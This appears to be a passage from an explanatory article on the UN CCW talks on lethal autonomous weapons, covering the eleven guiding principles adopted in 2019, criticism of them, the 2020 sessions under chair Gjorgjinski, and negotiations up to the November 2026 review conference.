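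In November, Gjorgjinski published his own summary, which included material he could not get into the report. It restored the substance of that passage, mentioning the risk that biased data could amplify gender and racial bias. It also recorded that many delegations considered meaningful human control necessary for complying with the law.

Other participants were more complimentary. An EEAS statement on behalf of the EU commended his "leadership and innovative approach", and the International Committee of the Red Cross thanked him for guiding the work successfully (ICRC, 2019). Diplomats routinely thank chairs, though, and the EU spoke at the start of the August meeting, before the difficult part.

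### Adoption in November

The treaty's parties met from 13 to 15 November 2019 and adopted the eleven guiding principles that the GGE had affirmed in August. They spent more effort on what the group should do next. Gjorgjinski and many states wanted its mandate to include the "development" of a normative and operational framework, meaning rules or standards and the practices for applying them. Russia replied that the GGE had no right to change its own mandate before the treaty's review conference in 2021, but the mandate still included the word "development".

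Russia did better on the timetable. Almost all the other states wanted 30 days of meetings over the next two years, while Russia wanted 20 and cited the treaty's poor finances. The parties settled on 10 days in 2020 and 10 to 20 in 2021.

### The eleven principles

In 2018, before Gjorgjinski became chair, the GGE listed ten of the principles as "possible" guiding principles. In 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added paragraph (c). The plain-language versions below follow the official order.

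| Principle | In plain words |
|---|---|
| (a) | The laws of war apply fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones. |
| (b) | People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should consider this throughout a weapon's life cycle. |
| (c), new in 2019 | People and machines should interact in ways that ensure lawful use. The right kind and amount of interaction depends on the situation and the weapon. |
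| (d) | States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including through a responsible human chain of command. |
| (e) | States must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, in line with their existing obligations. |
| (f) | States that develop or acquire these weapons should consider physical security, hacking, terrorist groups and proliferation. |
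| (g) | Risk assessment and risk reduction should be part of design, development, testing and deployment. |
| (h) | States should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law. |
| (i) | Policy makers should not treat the technology as if it were human. |
| (j) | Talks and policies should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology. |
| (k) | The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue and seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian concerns. |

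An introductory sentence says the group affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". They are not binding, and they contain no definition of an autonomous weapon, no prohibition and no minimum degree of human control.

Suppose an army launches a loitering weapon, which circles over an area until its sensors detect something that matches a target. Under the principles, the army should have checked that the weapon was lawful, and people in the chain of command would be accountable for the strike. The text does not specify how long the weapon may circle, how large the area may be, or whether somebody must be able to call it off. An army could send it over an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes or over a town for a day and claim both times to have considered the "operational context". The laws of war would apply in either case, but states disagree about what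 those laws require of the person who launches such a weapon.

Gjorgjinski recognised this gap and suggested in the Chair's summary that the group try to mark the boundaries of acceptable autonomy in selecting and engaging targets, then collect good practice for weapons within those boundaries. He did not say whether the boundaries should be prohibitions or exceptions, and he did not favour either a treaty or a declaration. He used his strongest language about procedure, calling work on a framework a "hard-won space for consensus among many policy options" and urging the parties to accept it. Legal, military and technical questions would come first, in 2020, and the last fifth of the two years' meeting time would be reserved for negotiation.

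### Were the principles worth having?

The British group Article 36 thought that most of the guiding principles added little. In its *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), Richard Moyes points out that no state had ever denied what principle (a) asserts. He considers the principle worse than redundant, because its focus on the laws of war draws attention away from human rights law, which matters when police use such weapons. Principle (e) repeats an existing treaty duty. On principle (h), Moyes argues that commanders don't need new weapons to comply with the law, because they can already do so, if necessary by not attacking.

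He also doubts the worry behind principle (j). The ban on blinding lasers had no evident effect on civilian technology, and states are unlikely to outlaw computers and sensors by accident.

Moyes argues that a commander may be formally accountable for a weapon that had too much freedom of action for the commander to reasonably be held responsible for the result. Principles (b) and (d) keep someone formally accountable in such a case, but they do not ensure that the person had any real influence over what happened.

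One argument for the principles is that they required consensus, so Russia and the United States had to accept that responsibility stays with people. Neither can easily argue later that a machine was to blame. Even Moyes sees some use in affirming this, and calls principle (c) a useful addition, though only as a placeholder for more substantial work. The Red Cross welcomed the same paragraph. Stop Killer Robots (2019) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, welcomed the 2018 principles in October 2019 while reminding states that more work remained.

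The principles seem reasonable as a starting point but weak as a substitute for rules. Their introduction presents them as guidance for the group's further work. But France and Germany had the same text included in a political declaration by the Alliance for Multilateralism, a grouping of like-minded states. Article 36 complained that this let the two countries claim to have delivered the declaration they had promised. According to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, some 40 members of the alliance later promoted the principles as a framework in their own right.

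### How Gjorgjinski came to chair again

Latvia's ambassador, Jānis Kārkliņš, was originally the chair for 2020. The June session was cancelled because of the pandemic, and Kārkliņš asked governments to explain in writing how they understood the principles and applied them at home. Bruun counts 23 commentaries and working papers, with 26 states among the contributors, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the corresponding chapter of SIPRI's next yearbook.

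These papers showed how much the principles had left open. Kārkliņš found agreement that the laws of war apply and that the principles cover a weapon's whole life cycle, but also found that states still had to work out what type and extent of human involvement the law requires. Finland and France thought the principles were ready for use at national level, while the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mainly developing countries, wanted further work on them first. Article 36 (2020) had doubts about the principles but found the commentaries a useful way for states to start explaining their positions in more detail.

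Gjorgjinski replaced Kārkliņš before the September session. Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* lists a letter on the new chair dated 27 August, less than four weeks before the session opened. Bruun records the change but gives no reason. The American delegation thanked Gjorgjinski for "stepping in to lead the GGE" in its opening statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020). He had chaired the previous year's talks and could start quickly, which may fully explain his appointment.

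### The September 2020 session

The group met from 21 to 25 September, partly in Geneva and partly online. Each delegation could send one person to the room. Representatives of 56 states took part, compared with an average of 90 at earlier meetings, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic talks re-convene*. The campaign, a coalition that wants a ban, thought the most likely reason for the drop was that registration opened late.

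Russia, which had argued for postponing the talks until everyone could meet in person, stayed away. Bruun suspects that some states, Russia in particular, may have used the dispute over formalities to stall the process. But Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela also criticised online meetings, and the critics pointed to practical problems with time differences and unequal access to technology.

The session ended without any decisions. Arab states and many others called for a treaty, while France, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States considered that premature. Gjorgjinski proposed separate legal, military and technological work streams, which the group had failed to agree on in 2019, but none began in 2020. The November session was then postponed because of the pandemic.

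### The chair's summary and its status

Gjorgjinski's summary of the 2020 discussions appeared on 19 April 2021, seven months after the session. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as a working paper by the chairperson, so it was his own account and the GGE had not adopted it.

The summary went further than the principles. Human Rights Watch (2021) quotes Gjorgjinski as finding "an emerging consensus" that fully autonomous weapons beyond human control cannot be used lawfully. He also reported a widely held view that the laws of war require human control, involvement or judgement. He listed the ability to deactivate or override a weapon among the relevant features of human-machine interaction. Several delegations had also considered limits on a weapon's range and duration relevant. Those limits are missing in the case of the loitering weapon.

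Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and chose its quotations accordingly, but its count supports the general picture. At least 30 of the 46 states that spoke used the term "human control". The word "consensus" is less justified, because Russia was absent and a consensus without Russia has no practical effect in this forum.

The recorded reactions concern the meeting and the principles more than the summary. In a paper dated 13 April 2021, six days before the summary came out, Russia said that the September meeting had "no official status". If so, the summary had none either. The disagreement had already helped to delay the parties' annual meeting in November 2020, and they did not agree on dates and office holders for 2021 until April. Other states thought the principles did not go far enough. Sri Lanka told the September session that the principles were not meant to be a regulatory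 framework and were not sufficient as one, and Algeria said that they were not an end in themselves.

### What became of the principles

Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, a Belgian ambassador, took over the chair in 2021. That year the GGE noted that the principles "may be further developed and elaborated", but it could not agree on conclusions, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. In 2023 the parties gave the group the more specific task of formulating elements of an instrument by 2026. The resulting draft text, revised in December 2025, replaced the principles as the main subject of negotiation.

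The last session of that mandate ended in the early hours of 5 September 2026 with an agreed report. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report includes a description of the weapons, restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law, and a statement that compliance requires human control and judgement, words that the United States had kept out in 2019. In other respects the report is narrower than the principles. Russia, the United States and others secured the removal of a reference to ethical considerations, which appear in the introduction to the principles, and of references to design and development, which principle (g) covers.

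The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Midway through, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). An all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections to a mandate to negotiate one, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the GGE will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be binding.
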